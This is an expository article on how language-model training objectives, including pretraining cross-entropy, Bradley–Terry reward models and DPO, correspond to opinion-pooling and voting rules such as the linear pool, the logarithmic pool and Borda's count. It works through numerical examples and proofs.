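# Machine learning training as opinion pooling and voting

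## Training losses, opinion pools and voting rules explained

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it first on writing by an enormous number of people, and later on the judgements of annotators who compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Authors contradict one another about facts and politics, and two annotators looking at the same pair of answers often mark different ones. Training combines these conflicting opinions into one model, which gives a single set of probabilities for the next word.

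Two older fields study that step. Opinion pooling, which belongs to statistics and philosophy, studies rules for combining people's probabilities, and voting theory, the best-known part of social choice theory, studies rules for combining their rankings. In the 2020s researchers began to work out which of these rules, if any, the standard training methods follow, and they now have a precise answer for several methods.

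### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the author actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The average of these penalties over the text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to reduce it. Suppose a thousand web pages contain the words "the best Beatles album is", and 600 continue with one title and 400 with another. The model cannot put probability 1 on both titles, and how it divides probability between them depends on the penalty.

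A pretrained model continues text, which is a different thing from answering questions well, so developers add a stage of preference tuning. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual pipeline. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and picks one. Behind the individual picks lies a population quantity, $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each answer a single score. Usually they assume the Bradley–Terry model, which ties preferences to score differences:

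$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of about 1.39 means that 80 people in 100 prefer the higher-scoring answer. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of $\log\big(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\big)$, where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator picked and $y^-$ is the one she rejected. The developers then tune the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the reference model, the model as it stood before this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

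The Bradley–Terry assumption usually comes with the explanation that annotators differ because each perceives the same underlying quality with some noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats conflict between them as measurement error. The explanation is reasonable for questions of arithmetic, but much less so if half the annotators want an answer about euthanasia to take a side and the other half want it to stay neutral. More data will not resolve that disagreement, and a single score per answer has to favour some annotators over others. Fitting the reward model then aggregates preferences, whether or not the developers intended it to.

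### What a loss picks out

A loss is a function that uses data to assign a penalty to every candidate solution. Its minimiser is the candidate with the lowest penalty. Losses can also describe group decisions that don't involve machine learning. Suppose three people guess that a book costs 1, 2 and 9 pounds, and we want the single number closest to all three guesses. If the penalty is the sum of squared distances, the minimiser is the mean, 4. If the penalty is the sum of plain distances, the minimiser is the median, 2. Changing the highest guess from 9 to 900 would raise the mean but leave the median at 2. Choosing the formula therefore also determines how much an outlier counts, even though neither formula refers to people or fairness.

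Training a language model has the same structure but involves far more numbers. Real training never reaches the exact minimiser, so theorists reason about an idealised optimum, which is the minimiser of the loss given unlimited data and a model that can give every answer its own value.

### Pooling probabilities

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) starts with a panel of three climate experts, who put the chance of more than one degree of warming in the next twenty years at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The obvious collective figure is the average, 0.5, but the panel could also give more weight to its most competent member or use another kind of average. The list of the three opinions is called a profile, and a pooling function assigns one collective probability distribution to each possible profile.

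The two pooling functions that matter most here are the linear pool, which is a weighted arithmetic average, and the logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric average rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They can give very different results. If one expert gives an event a 1 per cent chance and another gives it a 50 per cent chance, then with equal weights the linear pool gives about 26 per cent and the logarithmic pool about 9 per cent.

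Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, and perhaps as far back as Laplace. Stone asked when a decision based on the pooled distribution is at least as good as the worst of the decisions the members would have made alone. By the time of *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), the field had grown enough that Genest and Zidek needed a taxonomy of proposed solutions and an annotated bibliography.

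Much of the argument in this literature depends on whether the collective probability is meant to represent the members' views fairly or to give the best available estimate of the truth. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling has a good defence for the first purpose but not for the second, even if the weights favour competent members. It therefore matters which pool a training loss computes.

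Research on opinion pooling also uses losses, to encourage forecasters to report honestly. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) describes payment schemes in which a forecaster's reward depends on her stated probabilities and on what then happens. A scheme is strictly proper if she maximises her expected payment only by reporting exactly what she believes. Turning the payment into a penalty gives a strictly proper loss, such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest only when the stated distribution is the true one.

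### Counting rankings

Voters often can report only an order of preference, not probabilities. The formal treatment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* begins with votes between two options. For this case, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every profile of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when people change their votes. The theorem covers only two options, whereas a prompt to a language model has endlessly many possible answers.

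The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences among three options can form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three people. Person 1 ranks A above B above C, person 2 ranks B above C above A, and person 3 ranks C above A above B. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

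Even without a cycle, sensible rules can disagree about who wins. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates like this:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Candidate A wins under plurality rule because it has the most first places, eight, although 13 voters put it last. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every rival head to head: A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Candidate B wins under the rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, which adds up the votes each candidate receives across all its head-to-head contests. The totals are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. As a share, B's Borda score is about 0.70, meaning that on average 70 per cent of the voters prefer B to a randomly drawn rival, and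 C's is about 0.60. B scores higher than C despite losing to it by one vote because Borda's rule counts the size of each victory, and B takes all 21 votes against D.

To compare such rules, theorists write down axioms, which are requirements a good rule should meet, and ask which rules meet them. A typical axiom is unanimity, which requires the collective ranking to put one option above another if everyone prefers it. Kenneth Arrow called the conditions in his own theorem "value judgments", although the word "axiom" suggests something self-evident. He proved in 1951 that, for three or more options and two or more people, no rule can meet four conditions together. The rule must produce a collective ranking from every possible profile of individual rankings, respect unanimity, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and give no one person the power to dictate the result.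 Every rule therefore fails at least one of these conditions. Pairwise majority voting can fail to produce a collective ranking, as the cycle shows, and Borda's count lets opinions about a third option affect how the first two are ranked.

### From a loss to a rule

In social choice theory, an aggregation rule is a function from a profile to a collective result, so different procedures can carry out the same rule. For example, a training program that never counts votes still implements Borda's rule if it produces the same rankings as a clerk adding up Borda points by hand. Under this definition, one can ask which rule a training method follows.

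The central claim of the literature is that, for a given loss, there is an aggregation rule whose output is the loss's idealised optimum. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, take this view of every method of tuning on human feedback. Unlike an ordinary election, their rules take the reference model's probabilities as an input alongside the profile, and they return a new set of probabilities over the answers rather than a winner.

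Any loss with a unique minimiser defines a function from data to outcome, and any such function counts as an aggregation rule, so in one sense the claim that training is a form of aggregation is almost trivial. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines a loss-based voting rule this way, as a function that maps the voters' comparisons to the reward function with the smallest total loss. The claim becomes informative when someone shows that the rule is one voting theorists already understand, or proves that it satisfies or violates a particular axiom.

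The claim also concerns only the idealised optimum. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) use "implements" to mean that a loss has the same objective as a voting rule at the level of the whole population, restricted to the rankings that the model can represent. They make no claim about where a particular training run will stop. In a real model, feedback that answer $x$ beats answer $y$ can also shift the probability of a third answer that resembles one of them. Holliday and colleagues deliberately leave such effects out of their framework, so that any remaining odd behaviour must come from the aggregation method itself. A theorem in this setting is therefore only a prediction about a trained model, and experiments have to check it.

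Claims of this kind vary in strength. The strongest is an exact identity, where the optimum equals the rule's output. Holliday and colleagues prove one for DPO. If the comparisons connect the answers in both directions, the DPO objective has exactly one optimal set of probabilities, and it equals the output of a rule they call Reference-Tilted Bradley–Terry. They defined the rule to fit the objective, so the match is unsurprising, but it lets them test DPO against axioms as they would any voting rule.

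A weaker claim is that the optimum and the voting rule share only a ranking. If every annotator ranks all the answers and the reference model gives each answer the same probability, DPO's optimum puts the answers in the order of their Borda scores. The optimal probabilities can still be very different from those scores. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer the first of two answers, the Borda scores are 0.8 and 0.2. DPO's setting $\beta$ controls how closely the tuned model keeps to the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in favor of the first answer are $4^{10}$, or more than a million, to one. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* states that DPO raises the probability of answers in proportion to their Borda scores, which in this example is true at $\beta = 1$ and badly wrong at $\beta = 0.1$.

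The weakest claim is an analogy. Many sources go in and one output comes out, much as in an election, but nobody has matched the optimum to a rule. Authors do not always make clear which kind of claim they mean. An and Du (2026) write in the abstract of *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems "already implement social choice mechanisms", while the caption to their overview table uses the milder phrase "mathematically analogous". The strength of the claim determines which results carry over. If the optimum is exactly what the rule produces, every theorem about the rule is also a theorem about the optimum. If the two share only a ranking, only results about order carry over. If they are only analogous, no results carry over, though the analogy may suggest where to look for some.

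### Why the choice of loss matters

Suppose the four candidates in the table were answers to a prompt and the 21 voters were annotators. If a team fitted an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward model to all their comparisons, with every pair equally common, B would score highest because the scores follow the Borda order in that setting. C would come second, even though a majority prefers C to each of the other answers. An and colleagues construct losses designed to follow different rules, including Copeland's, which counts head-to-head victories and would put C first. The team could therefore change the top answer from B to C by changing the loss, even if the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

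Few teams consider the annotators' disagreement when they choose the logistic loss. There are good engineering reasons to use it, since it is smooth, easy to optimise and familiar from ordinary statistics. But Halpern and colleagues argue that it also fixes trade-offs between people with competing values, in a way that is hard to see. Looking for a neutral loss does not avoid the problem. Pairwise comparisons record only which answer people prefer, so Arrow's theorem applies to any method that turns every possible set of them into a complete ranking, and someone has to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

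## What pretraining computes when authors disagree

Of the thousand web pages about the best Beatles album, 600 name one title and 400 name another. A model that gives the first title probability $q$ and the second $1-q$ has an average cross-entropy loss of $-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$ on these pages. The loss is 0.98 at $q=0.9$ and 0.69 at $q=0.5$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at $q=0.6$. A lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that, for any fixed context, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency after that context in the training data.

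### Deriving the linear pool

Those frequencies come from authors, so the optimum also determines how much each author counts. Suppose author $i$ wrote a share $w_i$ of the text and continues a sentence with $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$. Suppose also, for now, that the sentence gives no clue about who is writing. The average penalty of a model that states the distribution $q$ is then

$$-\sum_i w_i\sum_y p_i(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; H(\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q), \qquad \bar p(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y).$$

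The first step only changes the order of the sums. The entropy $H(\bar p)$ does not depend on $q$, and it is the penalty that remains even when $q=\bar p$. The other term is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_y a(y)\log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)}$, which is zero when $a=b$ and positive otherwise. The minimum is therefore at $q=\bar p$, the linear pool of the authors' distributions. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the same decomposition for a single "true" distribution of text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and writes that distribution as an average over the experts who produced the data.

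Take two authors with equal shares. Asked the same question, the first writes "yes" with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The linear pool gives yes a probability of 0.45. The logarithmic pool is

$$q(y)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}{\sum_{y'}\prod_i p_i(y')^{w_i}}.$$

If one author answers yes with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.1, the geometric means are $\sqrt{0.8\times0.1}\approx0.283$ for yes and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.9}\approx0.424$ for no. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives yes a probability of 0.40. An ideally trained model would instead answer yes 45 per cent of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of 0.8 and 0.1.

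Drawing an answer from the linear pool is equivalent to picking an author at random, with probability equal to her share, and letting her answer. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*.

### How context changes the weights

Real text is full of clues about its author, such as spelling, vocabulary and the layout of the website. Author $i$'s documents that open with the words $x$ and continue with $y$ make up a fraction $w_i\,p_i(x)\,p_i(y\mid x)$ of all documents. Dividing by the fraction of all documents that open with $x$ gives the trained model's optimal answer:

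$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,p_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{w_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

The result is still a linear pool, but each author's weight is now the probability, by Bayes' rule, that she wrote the opening. If the question follows a paragraph that is three times as likely to come from the first author, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the trained answer is $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.1=0.625$. The more probable answer has switched from no to yes, although the authors' own probabilities are unchanged. With four independent clues of this strength, the odds in favour of the first author would be 81 to 1 and the trained answer would be 0.79, close to her 0.8.

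The weights depend on the context but are the same for every possible next word. Dietrich and List show that if weights vary from event to event, for example by giving each person more weight on the events she understands best, the collective probabilities can fail to sum to one. Weights that vary only with the context avoid this problem.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ask when such weights help. If every author faces the same questions equally often, a model that samples from the pool earns the average of the authors' scores and cannot beat the best of them, as Zhang and colleagues prove. It can do better if people write more about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer correctly 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, and each writes nine tenths of the text in her own field. On an even mix of questions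 either of them alone scores 60 per cent, while the pool scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=0.84$. For two authors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(w_a(x)-w_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is author $a$'s expected score on question $x$. On average, the better author must also be the one who writes more. The formula works against accuracy on a topic that attracts prolific people with a shared misconception, because quantity of text is all that earns weight.

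An ideal predictor would use these weights, and trained networks only approximate them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews a 2022 result that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple text-generating processes performs Bayesian inference when it reads a prompt. The result holds only if the processes are distinguishable and regular, and it does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) represents a language model's belief in a persona as odds that shift with each example in the prompt. The fitted formula includes a discount, so the odds move more slowly than under Bayes' rule. This suggests that a real model given four clues would move towards the first author but probably stop short of 0.79.

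Fine-tuning on demonstrations follows the same mathematics. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model is trained on them with cross-entropy, usually before preference tuning. At the idealised optimum, the model's distribution over answers is again a linear pool, in which each contractor's weight is the share of demonstrations she wrote. If the developers assign prompts to contractors at random, the prompt doesn't indicate who will answer it, so the first word comes from the average weighted by those shares. Each further word then shifts the weights towards the contractors who tend to start that way. A sampled answer can therefore read like the work of one person even though the model's distribution is an average.

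### Other losses and lower temperatures

Any strictly proper loss produces the linear pool, as cross-entropy does. For any loss $\ell(q,y)$, the average penalty over all authors is $\sum_y\bar p(y)\,\ell(q,y)$, which depends on the individual opinions only through their average $\bar p$. If the loss is strictly proper, this penalty is lowest at $q=\bar p$. For example, the Brier score, which is squared error on the probabilities, has the same optimum as cross-entropy.

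The logarithmic and quadratic losses rank imperfect answers differently. Neyman and Roughgarden note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) that the logarithmic score treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 as very different, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. A model too small to match the linear pool could therefore learn different approximations to it under the two losses.

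*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) contrasts proper losses with an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the model's answer is the one a person chose and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $\sum_y \bar p(y)\,q(y)$, and a model maximises it by putting all its probability on the most common answer. This is plurality rule. Suppose each of the 21 voters from the earlier table writes down her favourite candidate. A proper loss would train the model to give A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, while an exact-match reward would train it to answer A every time. Li and colleagues also found that exact-match training left their models further from the spread of human opinion than before.

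A developer can get much the same effect without retraining by lowering the temperature, which sharpens the model's distribution before it draws an answer. At temperature $T$ the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. At $T=0.1$ the two authors' pooled probability of yes drops from 0.45 to 0.12, and as $T$ approaches zero only the most common answer remains. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, but this is only loosely true, because the answer that wins is the most common one across texts, which may not be the one most authors favour. If three authors with equal shares write yes with probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, two of them lean towards yes, but the pooled probability of yes is 0.38, so the low-temperature answer is no.

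### Why log loss also leads to the logarithmic pool

As derived above, minimising log loss on the authors' text gives the linear pool. This seems at first to contradict a well-known result. Neyman and Roughgarden assign a pool to each strictly proper scoring rule, pairing the quadratic score with the linear pool and the logarithmic score with the logarithmic pool. In a later paper, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), they describe the logarithmic pool as in a certain sense the best choice for minimising log loss.

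Both results are correct, because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Pretraining minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)$. The authors generate the outcomes, and the pooled distribution $q$ is the forecast that the loss grades. Neyman and Roughgarden minimise $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$, where the experts' distributions are the forecasts and $q$ plays the part of the truth. On their reading, the logarithmic pool is the distribution that, if it were correct, would make the experts least wrong on average. For the two equal authors the averages are:

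| Pooled probability of yes | Average $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)$ | Average $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (linear) | 0.275 | 0.352 |
| 0.40 (logarithmic) | 0.281 | 0.347 |

Each pool does best on its own measure. Squared distance is the same in both directions, so the quadratic score leads to the linear pool either way. Lee and colleagues prove both KL results, but they call $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$ the "forward" divergence, while most machine learning researchers would call it "reverse" when $q$ is the distribution being fitted.

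Neyman and Roughgarden also give a practical reason for their pairing. Suppose a consultant earns the logarithmic score of her forecast and pays each of the two authors half the score that author's own forecast earns. If she reports 0.40, which is the logarithmic pool of their forecasts, she makes a profit of 0.347 whether the answer is yes or no. If she reports 0.45, she makes 0.464 on a yes but only 0.260 on a no. The logarithmic pool gives her the highest guaranteed profit. Pretraining minimises the average loss over the text and offers no such guarantee.

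### How the two pools behave

Both pools preserve unanimity, meaning that if everyone holds the same distribution, the pool returns it. Three properties show how the pools differ when people hold different distributions.

Linear pooling has the marginalisation property, so the collective probability of an event does not depend on how finely we divide the other possibilities. Suppose our two authors word their refusals differently. The first writes "no" with probability 0.18 and "nope" with probability 0.02, while the second writes "no" with probability 0.09 and "nope" with probability 0.81. The linear pool still gives "yes" a probability of 0.45. Under the logarithmic pool, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.40 to 0.53, because the authors disagree on how to word a refusal and this lowers the pooled probability of both wordings.

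Dietrich and List present a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that preserve unanimity and let the collective probability of each event depend only on the individual probabilities of that event. When the opinions being pooled are yes-or-no judgements instead of probabilities, similar axioms permit only a dictatorship, according to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*.

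The logarithmic pool instead satisfies external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and then updating on new information gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Updating multiplies everyone's distribution by the same likelihood $L$. The pool raises each updated distribution to the power $w_i$ and multiplies the results. Since the weights sum to one, the product contains exactly one factor of $L$, as it would if the group had pooled first and then updated.

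In the earlier example, suppose we pool the two authors' distributions over whole documents and then condition on the paragraph that is three times as likely from the first author. The linear pool gives 0.625. If we instead condition each author separately and then average with the original shares, we get 0.45. The logarithmic pool gives 0.40 in either order, so it makes no use of the clue about who is writing. Getting the same result in either order is an advantage for a panel of experts who have all read the same report, since nobody can change the verdict by choosing when to release it, but a program predicting the next word of a particular document needs that clue.

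The logarithmic pool also lets any author with positive weight veto a continuation. If one such author assigns it probability zero, the pool does too, while the linear pool only lowers its probability. Probabilities near zero also have a strong effect, so the logarithmic pool of 1 and 50 per cent is only about 9 per cent. Neyman and Roughgarden defend giving the confident forecaster this much influence if both forecasters are calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster needs strong evidence to go so low. Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 10 per cent likely happen 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

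The right pooling rule depends on how the opinions arose. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct if exactly one of several sources applies and we don't know which. Predicting text fits that description, since each document, or at least each passage, has one author, and the model has to infer who it is.

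Predicting what people write is different from judging whether a claim is true. Suppose two investigators start from even odds, gather independent evidence and each arrive at a probability of 0.9. Their odds multiply to 81 to 1, so the correct probability is about 0.99, but both the linear and the logarithmic pool return 0.9. A model that perfectly predicts what people write would therefore understate what their combined evidence supports. A test that only checks yes-or-no answers could miss the error, because 0.9 and 0.99 are both above one half.

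### What an average conceals

Li and colleagues use Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* to illustrate another limitation. Suppose half the viewers in one population see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In a second population, every viewer is torn equally between the two feelings. Both populations produce the same 50/50 split of recorded answers, so a loss that scores one prediction against one person's answer at a time cannot distinguish them. A model should find out whom it is talking to in the first population, but that information would not help in the second.

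The cost of pooling has an exact formula. Let $Y$ be a random person's answer and $B$ the belief she holds. Compared with a model that knows each person's belief, the pooled distribution loses an average log score of

$$I(Y;B\mid x)=\sum_b P(b\mid x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid b,x)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

the mutual information between answer and belief. For viewers who are certain but divided it is $\log 2\approx0.69$, and for viewers who share the same doubt it is zero. For our two authors it is 0.275, the figure in the first row of the table above, because the average divergence that training minimises is also the price of ignoring who is speaking.

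Adding demographic labels recovers only part of this loss. If a person's label $G$ adds no information about her answer once her belief is known, the loss is the sum of $I(Y;G\mid x)$, which a model can recover by conditioning on the label, and $I(Y;B\mid G,x)$, the disagreement among people who share a label. Li and colleagues therefore train a model to list beliefs, estimate how common each one is and predict the answers of the people who hold it.

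In ordinary pretraining, a model can lower the same loss by inferring what kind of source it is reading. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates the reduction for a toy corpus. With probability $\rho$ a text is reliable and always gives the correct answer, and otherwise its answer is drawn at random from $|\mathcal A|$ possible answers. With $\rho=0.8$ and 100 possible answers, the best predictor has a loss of 1.41 if it cannot distinguish the two kinds of text and 0.92 if it can. Learning an internal signal for reliability can therefore lower the loss by up to 0.49, even though nobody has labelled any text as true or false.

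### A network as a logarithmic pool

Lee and colleagues instead use the logarithmic pool to describe what is inside a network. They treat a trained model as a group of agents, each a probability distribution over outcomes. They start from the premise that most networks compute a score for each outcome, exponentiate the scores and rescale the results. If each score is a sum of several parts, the output is a product of several distributions, which is a logarithmic pool. The members of this pool are hypothetical components of the network, not the people who wrote its training text, so the proposal is compatible with the linear pool of authors.

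They define an agent's welfare as the expected logarithm of its own probabilities, and ask whether every agent can be better off under the pooled distribution $P$ than under its own distribution $P_i$. The change in welfare is

$$\Delta_i=H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

The agents cannot all gain under linear pooling. The entropy of a weighted average of distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, so the weighted average of the $\Delta_i$ is never positive, and at least one agent loses if they disagree. The agents also cannot all gain under logarithmic pooling with two outcomes. In the example, both authors lose because the pooled probability of 0.40 is closer to 0.5 than either 0.8 or 0.1.

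With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every agent. For example, two agents might both give the third outcome a probability of 0.90, while one gives the first two outcomes 0.03 and 0.07 and the other gives them 0.07 and 0.03. Their logarithmic pool raises the third outcome's probability to about 0.908, and each agent's welfare rises by about 0.006. Their linear pool leaves it at 0.90 and lowers each agent's welfare by 0.017. However, Lee and colleagues also construct groups of agents for which no choice of positive weights benefits every member.

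We can learn little about any particular network from these theorems. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct agents, so finding such a split is not evidence that the network contains those agents. They accept that their agents need not correspond to identifiable parts of a trained model. Their measure of welfare also treats a prediction as a preference. That may suit an agent that acts to bring about what it predicts, but not a forecaster who expects rain and would prefer sun.

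### What the identity assumes

The linear pool of authors is the optimum for a learner with unlimited data. Estimating it by counting requires each context to occur many times, but most long passages occur only once. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about chess, where after about 15 moves a game has usually reached a position that few players in the data faced. If a context occurs once, the frequencies give probability 1 to whatever came next. A new context has no frequencies to count, so the model's prediction depends on how it generalises from similar passages.

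The derivation also assumes that the model can fit a separate distribution to each context. A real network uses the same parameters for every context, so fitting one author's views on one subject can change the network's answers on another.

The formula also pools beliefs only if authors write each answer with the probability they assign to it, because the $p_i$ are probabilities of writing something, not of believing it. Suppose the two authors privately give yes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, but each writes only the answer she finds likelier. One always writes yes and the other always writes no, so the trained model gives yes a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.45. Novelists, satirists and people quoting their opponents widen the gap between what people write and what they believe, and anyone who holds a view without writing about it has no influence.

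Finally, the weights depend on how much text each author has in the training data. Someone who posts ten times as much as her neighbour has ten times the weight, regardless of what she knows, and a passage copied by a hundred sites counts a hundred times unless the developers remove the duplicates. Developers also change the weights when they filter out one website or repeat another during training. Dietrich and List's procedural defence of linear pooling rests on fair representation of the members, which might require equal weights, but the training loss does not make the weights equal.

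## How reward models rank answers: the Borda result

Pretraining pools what authors wrote, whereas a reward model has to turn annotators' choices between pairs of answers into one score per answer.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use five people and three colours to show how a reward model's ranking can go wrong. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but a reward model fitted to all their comparisons gives red the highest score.

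Red comes first because the fitted scores follow Borda's rule. Red wins five votes against green and two against blue, for a total of 7. Blue wins three votes against each rival, for a total of 6, and green wins only 2. Giving each option two points for every first place and one for every second produces the same totals. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* shows that the two ways of counting always agree on the order when everyone ranks all the options.

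One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. An and Du suggest that this could help explain why some tuned models feel like a "safe average", though this is a hypothesis and not a measured effect.

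The case against red is that its lead depends on green. If red and blue were the only options, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding green puts red ahead, even though nobody prefers green to red and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

### Proving the result

Fix one prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developers draw answers for comparison. If they draw both answers in each pair independently from $D$, the average Bradley–Terry loss over the whole population is

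$$\mathcal L(r)=-\sum_{y,z}D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, a small change to any one score must leave the loss flat. The score $r(y)$ appears in every comparison between $y$ and another answer $z$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so the votes for $y$ contribute $-P(y\succ z)\,(1-\sigma)$ to the slope and the votes against it contribute $(1-P(y\succ z))\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is short for $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. These add up to $\sigma-P(y\succ z)$, and therefore

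$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

Setting the slope to zero at the minimiser $r^\star$ gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z)}_{\text{Borda score of }y}=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r^\star(y)-r^\star(z)\big).$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The right side is the share that the fitted model predicts it will win. The best scores therefore reproduce every answer's overall win rate.

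We still need to show that a higher win rate means a higher score. Define $f(t)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t-r^\star(z))$. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. By the equation above, the Borda score of $y$ is $f(r^\star(y))$, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

The fitted scores match the totals even if annotators don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model says, though the scores can then be wrong about individual pairs. If annotators do follow the model, the scores also reproduce the vote on each separate pair.

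### What the scores leave out

If all pairs are equally common, the scores fitted to the five people's preferences are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Green's score is set to zero because only differences between scores matter. The gap between red and blue implies that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but the true figure is 40 per cent.

In a different group of five, three people rank red, blue, green; one ranks blue, red, green; and one ranks green, blue, red. The totals are again 7, 6 and 2, and the fitted scores are identical.

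| Preference | First group | Second group | Fitted model, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 80% | 78% |

Most of the first group prefer blue to red, and most of the second prefer red to blue, but nothing in the scores distinguishes them. We can see why by rewriting the loss. When all pairs are equally common, it is proportional to

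$$\sum_{\{y,z\}}\log\big(e^{r(y)}+e^{r(z)}\big)-\sum_y W(y)\,r(y),$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of different answers and $W(y)$ is the total of $y$'s vote shares against its rivals. The votes enter only through these totals, so fitting the scores throws away the record of who beat whom.

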